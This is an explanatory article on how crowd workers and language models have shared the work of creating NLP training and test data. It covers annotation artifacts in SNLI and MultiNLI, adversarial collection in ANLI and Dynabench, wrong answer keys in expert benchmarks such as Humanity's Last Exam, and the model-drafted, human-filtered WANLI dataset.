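# Models draft, people filter: human-AI collaboration in making training data

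## How people came to write training data, and what went wrong

In human-AI collaboration on dataset creation, people and language models share the work of producing examples that train or test other models. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and can classify text or write more of it. Until about 2021, people wrote most of these examples, usually online for small payments. Since then, many projects have had a model draft the examples and people accept, reject, label or correct them. Some projects have removed people almost entirely. The best arrangement depends a good deal on what people do well and badly, and the older practice produced plenty of evidence about that.

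A training example pairs an input, such as a film review, with the output a model should learn to give, such as the word "positive". An output chosen from a short fixed list is called a label, and a model that assigns labels is a classifier. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from general text and train it a little further on examples of one task, which is called fine-tuning. They then test it on examples they held back, called the test set, and count the share it labels correctly. But the training set and the test set usually come from the same collection effort. If the people who wrote the examples had a habit, it appears in both sets, and a model can score well by relying on that habit instead of learning the task.

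### Work by the piece

Researchers bought their examples in bulk on crowdsourcing platforms. The best known was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005 and described as a marketplace for "microtasks", paid by the task. A "requester" split a job into small tasks and posted them for approved workers to complete from home. Kauffman (2026), who did this work full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people were signed up at one point, and describes low pay and mass rejections of finished work. The pay came "a few cents at a time", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as the platform's last day.

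Piecework rewards speed, and requesters also tended to screen workers and then rely heavily on the few who passed. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, estimated that language datasets typically had about one worker for every hundred to thousand examples, and that a handful of those workers wrote most of the data.

### Three sentences for every caption

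The consequences showed most clearly in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). NLI seems like a fair test of language understanding, but the main early datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network.

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) had people write the sentences. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs of sentences, which make up the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). Because workers wrote each new caption to fit a given label, the captions were already labelled, with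 equal numbers of each label. Using captions also resolved an old ambiguity about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same boat, and two captions for one photograph can safely be read that way.

To check the labels, the researchers had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs again. A label stood if three of the five people involved agreed on it, which happened for 98% of these pairs. When the researchers found that some early checkers were guessing at random, they restricted the checking to about 30 workers they trusted. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, then repeated the exercise with 387 workers and ten kinds of English, from government reports to telephone calls, to produce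 MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs. Five of the ten kinds appear only in the development and test data, so that researchers can test a model on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

All this checking asked whether each label was right for its own pair. The trouble lay in what the pairs had in common.

### Guessing the label from half the question

Suppose a worker sees the premise "A baker is sliding two loaves into a brick oven." The quickest way to write a true sentence is to swap specific words for general ones, as in "A person is preparing food." The quickest way to write a false one is to deny everything, as in "Nobody is near the oven." For the sentence that might be true, the worker keeps the scene and adds a motive, as in "A baker is baking bread to feed the wedding guests." The next premise is "Three girls are painting a fence", and the same recipes give "Some people are doing an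 activity", "Nobody is painting" and "Three girls are painting a fence to earn pocket money." All of these sentences are correct for their labels, but a classifier trained on a few thousand of them can predict the label without the premise. Given only "Nobody is painting", it predicts contradiction, because hypotheses containing "nobody" nearly always have that label in its training data.

An accidental pattern like this, which gives away the label, is called an annotation artifact. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% right on the kinds of text it was trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared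 with about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported the same weakness in six of the ten NLI datasets it covered.

To see which words were responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word appears under that label as often as it would by chance, and rises as the word and label occur together more often. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", and clauses of cause or purpose, pointed to neutral. Negations pointed to contradiction, as did "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks were neutral,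 and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed. Some workers had evidently just deleted words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. No single word was very common, though, so the workers must have used many different shortcuts.

Some of these patterns probably came from the instructions workers were given. The SNLI instructions included a worked example in which two dogs run through a field. Its model answers were that there are "animals outdoors", that some puppies are running "to catch a stick", and that the pets are sitting on a couch. These answers use a general word, leave out the number of dogs and add a purpose clause, and Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers.

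Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the leading NLI models of the time used these clues. They split each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On the familiar genres of MultiNLI, the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The headline scores therefore greatly overstated what the models could do. But they still reflected some real ability, since 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, on examples picked because the obvious clues mislead there.

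Deleting the easy examples does not repair the data. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead. The deletion also removes facts the model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal. Each example is correct on its own, so a second worker checking one pair at a time will not find the fault, which is in the distribution of the examples.

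Hurried people account for less of this than one might expect, judging by *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025). Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and collected hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' data, against 72% on the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 alone used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Models do not get tired and are not paid by the piece, so the task itself (write something false about this scene, thousands of times over) must invite formulas from whoever does it. The drafts were unfiltered and came from 2023 models, so the result shows more about the risks of unfiltered drafts than about drafting with models in general. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026)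 cites a similar problem outside NLI, in multiple-choice tests on which models can sometimes pick the right answer with the question removed.

### Learning the worker

False success can come from shortcuts that most workers share or from a single prolific worker's personal style. Geva and colleagues used BERT, a standard language model of the time, to look for effects of personal style in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (84 workers) and CommonsenseQA (132 workers).

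They began by adding the worker's ID to every example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, though the middle gain is small enough to be chance. Then they removed the IDs and trained BERT to name the author of each example, choosing among the five most productive workers and "other". They scored this with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the examples credited to a worker that the worker really wrote. Recall is the share of the worker's examples that the model credits to them. Then

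F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. The scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the top workers on CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA. On MultiNLI they stayed below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues also ran the test that matters most for practice, which was whether a model works on examples from workers who contributed nothing to its training data. They held out all the examples by a small group of workers, trained on the rest, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for every group they tried, while on the other two datasets it fell in only about half the cases. To check whether some workers simply write harder questions, the researchers held out one prolific worker at a time and moved between a tenth and three tenths of that worker's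 examples into the training set. Accuracy on the remainder quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, which would not happen if the questions were merely hard, but it barely changed on MultiNLI.

So models do learn the habits of individual annotators in two of the three datasets. The exception is MultiNLI, the largest, where the work was spread more evenly. MultiNLI still has the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found, which suggests that its workers shared some habits. Adding workers dilutes each person's style but doesn't remove a shortcut that everyone takes. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets, which also helps only with personal style.

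### Measuring variety and agreement

Complaints that a dataset is repetitive or that its labels are unreliable need to be supported with numbers. "Diversity" has at least three meanings, and a dataset can be diverse in one sense but not in another.

Diversity of wording is the easiest kind to count. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced distinct-2, the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of words. If a chatbot answers "I don't know" twice, it has used six words and two different pairs, so the score is 0.33. If its second answer is "ask your sister" instead, there are four different pairs and the score is 0.67. The score tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common pairs repeat, so it is only fair to compare samples of similar size. The score also rises when the chatbot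 merely rephrases its answer, for example by saying "I haven't a clue" the second time.

Researchers measure diversity of meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) averaged the distances between the embeddings of every pair of texts in a dataset. A higher average is not always better, since random text would be very diverse by this measure but useless.

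Developers want a dataset that covers the cases a model will meet when it is tested, which is how Chung and colleagues define a diverse dataset. No general formula measures coverage, but developers can list the kinds of case that matter and count how many appear, or train a model on the data and give it an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that someone collected in a different way. A dataset can score well on the other two measures and still have poor coverage. For example, a thousand hypotheses that each deny a different caption would have varied wording and lie far apart in embedding space, but they would teach a model only one kind of contradiction.

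Agreement between annotators needs a correction for luck. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of a model's drafts. If they decided by rolling dice they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa takes this out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of the drafts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to larger groups. Bowman and colleagues report 0.70 for SNLI, with the most agreement on contradiction (0.77) and the least on neutral (0.60).

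A good kappa shows that people answer consistently, but Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people can be consistently wrong, for instance when they all read an unclear instruction in the same way. F1 has a similar limit, because a score applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a fact-checking model to label claims as having too little evidence, using examples in which a placeholder replaced the evidence. The model's F1 for that label was 1 on further examples of the same sort and 0 on claims with related but inadequate evidence.

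### Who does what

A person can do five jobs in making a dataset. They can write an example from scratch, as the SNLI workers did. They can edit an existing text. They can label a text, which includes label correction, or replacing a wrong label without changing the text. They can choose the best of two or more candidates. Or they can discard a text that is faulty or irrelevant to the task. A person who does any of the last four to a model's output, with only light changes to the text, is a human filter. Writing requires people to invent examples quickly, which is what produced the artifacts, while the other jobs mostly require judgment.

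There are three competing views on how to divide these jobs. The first is that people should keep writing but under better conditions, with clearer prompts, a wider pool of workers, or adversarial data collection, in which they write examples meant to make a particular model fail. The second is that models should draft and people should filter. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *WANLI*, reasoning that crowd workers reliably write correct examples but struggle to write varied ones. They therefore had a model compose new NLI pairs and asked workers to label, revise or discard them. The third is that automatic filters, meaning programs or models that decide which drafts to keep, can replace people in judging too.

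## The case for people writing the examples

The SNLI workers wrote in bulk, and the worked example in their instructions suggested several of the shortcuts they later took. One argument for human writing is that researchers should try changing those conditions before handing the writing to a model. The other is that a model drafts from what it has already learned, so its drafts are least likely to contain the facts and kinds of reasoning it lacks, which are what new data should supply. Someone who knows that Rwanda has no coast can write an example that depends on that fact, whether or not any model has learned it.

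### Writing compared with labelling

If writing produces the artifacts, one remedy is to stop asking workers to write. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tested this on news text and Wikipedia. Some workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, as for MultiNLI. Others only labelled pairs of existing sentences matched by a program. One program searched a large body of text for similar sentences. Another paired an English sentence from Wikipedia with an English translation of its counterpart in a language such as German or Japanese. The researchers spent the same on each method (about $1,800 per news dataset and $1,400 per Wikipedia dataset). Labelling a pair cost about half as much as writing one, so the labelled datasets were about twice as large.

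The extra pairs did not help. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on each dataset and averaged its accuracy over nine NLI test sets. Its accuracy was 56.6% with written news pairs and 53.6% with written Wikipedia pairs, compared with 52.8% and 53.8% with similar sentences and 48.7% with translated ones. The gap was wider when they trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on five other language tasks. The written data barely changed its average score on those tasks, while the matched pairs lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3 points. BERT, however, gained slightly from every dataset. The matched pairs also had their own artifact. In the news set, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their words when the label was entailment and 22% to 23% otherwise, so a model could guess the label by counting shared words.

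Vania and colleagues conclude that writing is still the best way known to collect NLI data and that researchers should work on improving it. Their result is strong evidence against using found sentences, but much weaker evidence against using models as writers, since no model composed hypotheses for the task. They mention GPT-3 as an untried alternative that might add its own biases.

### Better instructions and feedback

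Two experiments in 2021 measured how better working conditions affect the data people write. For *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had about a hundred workers write NLI hypotheses in three groups over five weekly rounds. The first group, the baseline, had only MultiNLI-style instructions. For the second, linguists studied each week's output, computed which words had the highest PMI with each label, and banned five to seven more of them for the following week. They also paid bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no content word with its premise. The third group had the same bans and bonuses, plus a chatroom where workers could question the linguists.

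The constraints reduced the faults they targeted. By the last round, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the baseline group's checked examples, 82% on those written under the linguists' rules and 84% on the chatroom group's. A hypothesis-only model improved as data accumulated in all three groups, but significantly less in the two with linguists. However, training on the linguists' data did not improve performance on other kinds of text or on an adversarial test, and the chatroom had no measurable effect. With a linguist's time counted at $40 an hour, an example cost 38 cents in the baseline group, 31% more with the linguists' rules and 59% more with both the rules and the chatroom.

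*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports a randomized trial of four ways to collect multiple-choice questions. Asking writers to explain their questions did not, by itself, make the questions harder. The questions got harder when the researchers trained the writers, sent them experts' feedback on each batch, and kept only the writers whom the experts rated well. On questions where all the checkers agreed on the answer, the gap between human and model accuracy was then twice as large on average as under the ordinary procedure. Feedback from other crowd workers did not have this effect. Expert attention therefore makes test questions harder, but Parrish and colleagues looked for a general benefit to model training and found none.

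### Writing to beat a model

In adversarial data collection the feedback comes from a model, and it comes while the worker is still writing. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, set out the procedure for a dataset usually called ANLI:

1. A worker sees a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will get wrong.
2. The model labels the hypothesis, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
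3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times later on. If it is wrong, the worker explains why it may have failed.
4. Two other people label the example, and a third breaks a tie. If they confirm the writer's label, the writer earns a bonus.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the results and start another round against it.

One passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage entails this, but the model labelled it "neutral". Of the examples Nie and colleagues analysed, 58% depended on outside facts or further reasoning of this sort. This is good evidence that people can supply what a model lacks.

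Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples, including many that the model got right, and 3,200 test examples, all confirmed model errors. The adversary was a BERT model in the first round and, in later rounds, a group of RoBERTa models that took turns so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single one. Confirmed errors made up 18% of examples in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third. The average time to obtain one rose from a little over three minutes to almost six, then fell to just under five. As Geva and colleagues recommend, Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test set. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on those workers' examples, a far smaller drop than Geva and colleagues saw on OpenBookQA.

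Nie and colleagues measured the training value of the new examples by substituting them for an equal number of SNLI and MultiNLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three rounds rose from 48%, 25% and 31% to 73%, 42% and 41%, and its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI stayed the same. The model seems to have learned the skills that the writers happened to target. Writers in the early rounds had relied heavily on numbers to fool the model, and in a further comparison, adding ANLI to the training data raised accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%. On the hard part of the SNLI test, where the hypothesis-only classifier had failed, the score rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%.

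ANLI also contains artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI and the older data scored 46% on the second round and 43% on the third, where guessing would give 33%. A model that was also given the passages scored only two or three points higher. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to reading comprehension and varied the strength of the model workers had to beat. A worker read a paragraph, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The worker won if the model's answer shared few words with the highlighted one (a word-overlap F1 of 40% or less). Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five winning questions. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, ranging from BiDAF, an older and weaker design, to RoBERTa. For each set, they then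 trained a new RoBERTa on 10,000 of the questions and tested it on SQuAD, a standard dataset whose writers had no model to beat.

| Model the workers had to beat | Workers' success rate | Questions another person could answer | RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SQuAD's own questions) | – | – | 82.8 |
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 80.0 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 75.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 72.1 |

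Questions written to beat stronger models were also harder for people, and training on them helped less with ordinary questions. But questions written against a weaker model were still useful for training a stronger one. On the questions written to beat RoBERTa, a RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions scored 22.1. Training on questions written against BiDAF, the weaker model, raised this to 39.9, almost as high as training on questions written against RoBERTa (41.0).

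*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Between a third and 44% of the examples collected for each task were confirmed model errors. For the sentiment task, some workers wrote from scratch and others edited a sentence from a real review until the model misclassified it. The edited sentences used more varied language, so a better prompt did help with one of the old complaints. Kiela and colleagues admit that the method is expensive. A validated ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the cost rises as models improve and more attempts fail. Later researchers tried to reduce the cost with generative annotation assistants, which are models that suggest questions for the writer to use or edit.

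### Training on hard cases

Training a model on adversarial questions should make it better at answering them, but it is less obvious whether the model gets better at anything else. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a large study that randomly assigned question writers to fool BERT, to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. The adversarial writers got 15 cents more for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced some 150,000 questions.

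Kaushik and colleagues then built adversarial and ordinary training sets with the same number of questions about each passage. Training on adversarial questions usually gave better results on the *Beat the AI* tests, where it raised RoBERTa's exact-match score by roughly 6 to 10 points. On twelve other datasets, training on ordinary questions mostly gave better results. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the twelve, and by more than 10 points on six of those. The clearest exception was DROP, whose writers had also tried to write questions that a model couldn't answer.

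The study also separates two possible causes of the lower accuracy. BERT answered 56.4% of SQuAD questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on a random sample of questions by people who were trying to fool it, and 42.6% after training only on the questions that succeeded. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from discarding the questions the model could answer, and a third from asking people to fool it. In samples of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A model trained only on their successes saw few questions about dates, which may help explain its lower score.

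Supporters of the method recommend mixing the two kinds of data. Bartolo and colleagues found that RoBERTa no longer did worse on SQuAD when they added SQuAD's own training questions to any of their three sets. It scored 86.5 to 86.7, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, mixing narrowed the gap, but adding ordinary questions was still often better. Mixing therefore prevents most of the harm, but these results don't show that the extra expense was worthwhile.

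A better reply is that one round is too few. Workers who attack a fixed model keep returning to the same weaknesses, but once the model has learned from their attacks they have to look elsewhere, and over many rounds their examples should cover most of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) tested this with 20 rounds of NLI writing under three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model that changed over the rounds. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that training on many successive rounds did improve performance. The test used new hypotheses about the same passages, so the result shows that persistent attack can cover a narrow domain well. Dynabench's hate speech project offers similar evidence on a realistic task. After four rounds of attack by trained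 analysts, its model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests for hate speech detection, but the project had no comparison group of analysts writing without a model.

### Tests that depend on the adversary

Adversarial examples are also used as test questions, where the choice of adversary matters more. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a researcher builds a new test from the 20 it missed. Model B also answers 80 of the 100 correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it gets about 16 of those 20 right. The two models are equally good, yet on the new test A scores 0% and B scores about 80%. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such tests reward developers for building models that are different without being better. They add that keeping only the questions the adversary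 fails can remove whole skills that the task requires, because the adversary already handles them well.

Phang and colleagues measured both the difficulty and the instability. They filtered four existing datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. Their algorithm, AFLite, takes the adversary's internal representation of each example and trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. It deletes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until there is little left to delete. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. With the scores so close together, the models' ranking changed a lot from one adversary to the next. Models that shared a starting point with the adversary did especially badly.

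This is evidence about the selection step, since AFLite only deletes examples and nobody in the experiment wrote any. But Phang and colleagues saw similar patterns in smaller checks on ANLI and the *Beat the AI* data. Bartolo and colleagues also found that some of the difficulty came from chance in a single training run. When they retrained BERT on the same data from a different random start, it correctly answered about a fifth of the questions on which the original model had scored zero.

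Kiela and colleagues accept most of these objections. To address them, they propose putting several different models in the loop at once and reporting results on every earlier round and on ordinary tests. Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary tests by making them larger, checking them more carefully and having experts work alongside crowd workers. They do not want experts to write everything, because experts tend to write about the phenomena they study.

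### Expert exams and wrong answer keys

Kiela and colleagues predicted that as models improved, finding their mistakes would require experts. The best-known test of this later kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), assembled for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, including one on translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and one on the tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers screened submissions with leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1. According to Scale AI, 13,000 submissions went on to expert review, and 3,000 were in the first public release. The final version has 2,500.

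In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer in full. FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) later revised the exam more systematically, though some questions are still in dispute.

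Careless review is only part of the explanation, because the screen itself concentrates errors. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer counts as having failed, and the question survives. Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and a the model's accuracy on sound questions. If the model "fails" every question with a wrong key, then among the survivors

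share with wrong keys = e / [ e + (1 − e)(1 − a) ]

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys. If the model answers half of the sound questions correctly, about 10% of the questions that survive filtering are faulty. That share rises to 34% if the model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, and to 84% if it answers 99%. The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are due to wrong keys. Questions with no clear answer also survive, which fits the finding by Phang and colleagues that filtering favours examples on which annotators disagree.

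The effect was already visible in ANLI. In the second round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 16.6% of examples, but other people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases (8.1% of all examples). Without that check, writers would have earned bonuses for the unconfirmed half too. An ordinary reader can check an NLI example, but checking a question about hummingbird anatomy takes another specialist with time to look it up.

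Several 2026 studies found that many apparent model errors were faults in the benchmark or dataset. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts audit six physics benchmarks, and faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they examined. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image datasets that keep only pictures that models misclassify. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from the standard ImageNet collection had no correct label among the accepted answers, compared with 11% in ImageNet itself. The rate was only about 10% in ImageNet-A, which was also built from model failures, so selecting such pictures doesn't always concentrate labeling errors. ImageNet-A used a single older model as its screen, while ImageNet-Hard kept only images that a newer model misclassified in all 324 crops it tried. A less strict screen may well let through fewer errors.

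Some recent projects have adjusted the method. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps factual questions that five openly available models all miss, and uses those models so that the systems it ranks don't affect which questions are chosen. This addresses dependence on the adversary but not wrong answer keys. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions, checks validity separately from difficulty. People verified a pool of 68,214 questions, and the researchers then removed every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466. Even after a careful check, removing so many questions can greatly increase the share with wrong keys. If 1% of the pool still had wrong keys and all four models were marked wrong on those questions, they would make up about a fifth of the final test.

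The examples that survive are therefore worth checking again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did this on a small scale, returning to the original exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The answer key for a high-school exam was wrong on two of its 25 multiple-choice questions. Most of the other questions that nearly every model missed were hard, or depended on a picture or an earlier question.

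## The case for people filtering what models draft

The opposite approach to adversarial collection is to have people write as little as possible. Liu and colleagues, who made the WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI) dataset this way, start from the observation that people's knowledge of language is largely subconscious. A fluent speaker can tell almost at once whether one sentence follows from another but can't list all the ways this can happen, which helps explain the recipes that SNLI's writers used. Language models have roughly the opposite strengths. They easily produce varied wording, but much of it is wrong, trivial or garbled. It therefore makes sense for a model to draft and for people to judge the results.

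One objection to this argument is that a model can't draft what it hasn't learned. Liu and colleagues reply that GPT-3, the model they used, never needs to solve the examples it writes. If its prompt contains five pairs of sentences that share a pattern, it can often produce a sixth, even if it would have labelled the first five wrongly. In WANLI, the patterns come from the crowd workers who wrote MultiNLI. The method can make a rare human pattern common, but it has no deliberate way of finding patterns that no worker wrote. It also doesn't try to supply new facts. The reviewers' guidelines allow only minimal background knowledge, and Liu and colleagues argue that the outside facts in many ANLI examples are a separate problem from entailment.

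### Copying a rare pattern

The first stage uses a method called dataset cartography to find MultiNLI examples worth copying. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained a model in several passes over a training set, called epochs. After each epoch, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's assigned label. For each example, the average of these probabilities is the model's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Examples whose probability stays high are easy to learn. Those whose probability stays low are hard to learn, and many of them are mislabeled. For ambiguous examples, the probability varies widely between epochs.

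Liu and colleagues chose ambiguous examples because earlier work had found that training on them improves results on out-of-distribution tests. This may be because they include exceptions to common shortcuts. For example, a model may learn early in training that "nobody" signals a contradiction. The premise "The office was empty" and the hypothesis "Nobody was in the office" break that rule, so the model gets this pair wrong for several epochs before learning it.

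Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI for five epochs and selected the most ambiguous quarter of the examples with each label. They excluded telephone transcripts because drafts modelled on them needed too much editing, which left 98,176 seeds. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label that had the closest internal representations in RoBERTa. Because this RoBERTa had learned to do NLI, neighbouring examples tend to need similar reasoning, even when their topics differ. One group includes a sentence about legal aid in six states and another about the best seasons for sightseeing. Both require the reader to work out what is left when part of a whole is removed.

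In the second stage, GPT-3 wrote new pairs. Each prompt listed one group of five, ending with the seed, and asked for a pair of sentences with the same relationship. The researchers sampled five drafts from each prompt. The seed from the group above led to this one:

| | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Seed from MultiNLI | 5 percent probability that each part will be defect free. | Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. |
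| Draft by GPT-3 | 1 percent of the seats were vacant. | 99 percent of the seats were occupied. |

The topic has changed from factory parts to seats, but the logic is the same. The whole run took three days in November 2021 and cost $677.89.

### Scoring the drafts

GPT-3 produced 372,404 properly formatted pairs. In 79,278 of them, more than a fifth, the hypothesis just repeated the premise. Simple rules removed these, pairs copied from the prompt, and a few other obvious failures, leaving 287,241 pairs.

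Liu and colleagues wanted to keep only the ambiguous drafts, but they couldn't calculate variability in the usual way, which requires a correct label and a place in the training set. The drafts had neither. So they devised a substitute called estimated max variability. They had saved a copy of RoBERTa after each epoch, known as a checkpoint, and they ran every draft through all five checkpoints. For a draft x,

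σ(x) = max over labels y of SD { p₁(y | x), p₂(y | x), …, p₅(y | x) }

where pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the checkpoint from epoch e gives to label y, and SD is the standard deviation.

Suppose the five checkpoints give "entailment" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The mean is 0.48, the squared distances from it add up to 0.268, and the standard deviation is √(0.268 / 5), or about 0.23. If "contradiction" stays at 0.1 throughout, its standard deviation is 0. "Neutral" takes up the rest of the probability, so its standard deviation is also about 0.23. The draft's score is the largest of the three standard deviations, about 0.23. A draft whose entailment probability climbed steadily from 0.95 to 0.99 would score about 0.01.

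The researchers kept the highest-scoring half of the drafts, taking equal numbers from the prompts for each label. The score relies on the assumption that adding one example to the training set would hardly have changed the model. To check the score, they held out 3,928 MultiNLI examples, estimated their variability, and compared the estimates with the actual variability in a model trained on everything. The correlation was 0.53, so the estimates account for only about 28% of the variation. That is enough to raise the share of ambiguous drafts, but many individual scores will be wrong. A garbled draft may also score highly, since nonsense can make the probabilities vary too.

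### Two reviewers for every pair

Liu and colleagues sent 118,724 of the remaining pairs to Mechanical Turk, where two people reviewed each one. Reviewers could make small changes to the premise and hypothesis, then either chose a label or discarded the pair. Guidelines covered the common difficulties. For example, "She knows that the shop is shut" entails that the shop is shut, but "She said that the shop is shut" does not, because she may be wrong.

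If either reviewer discarded a pair, the researchers dropped it. They accepted a revision only if both reviewers had revised the pair, and then used one of the two versions at random. If both left the text alone but chose different labels, the researchers picked one label at random. This left 107,885 pairs, or 91% of those reviewed, and 3.54% of the remaining pairs contain a revision. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the reviewers' labels was 0.60 on pairs that neither had revised.

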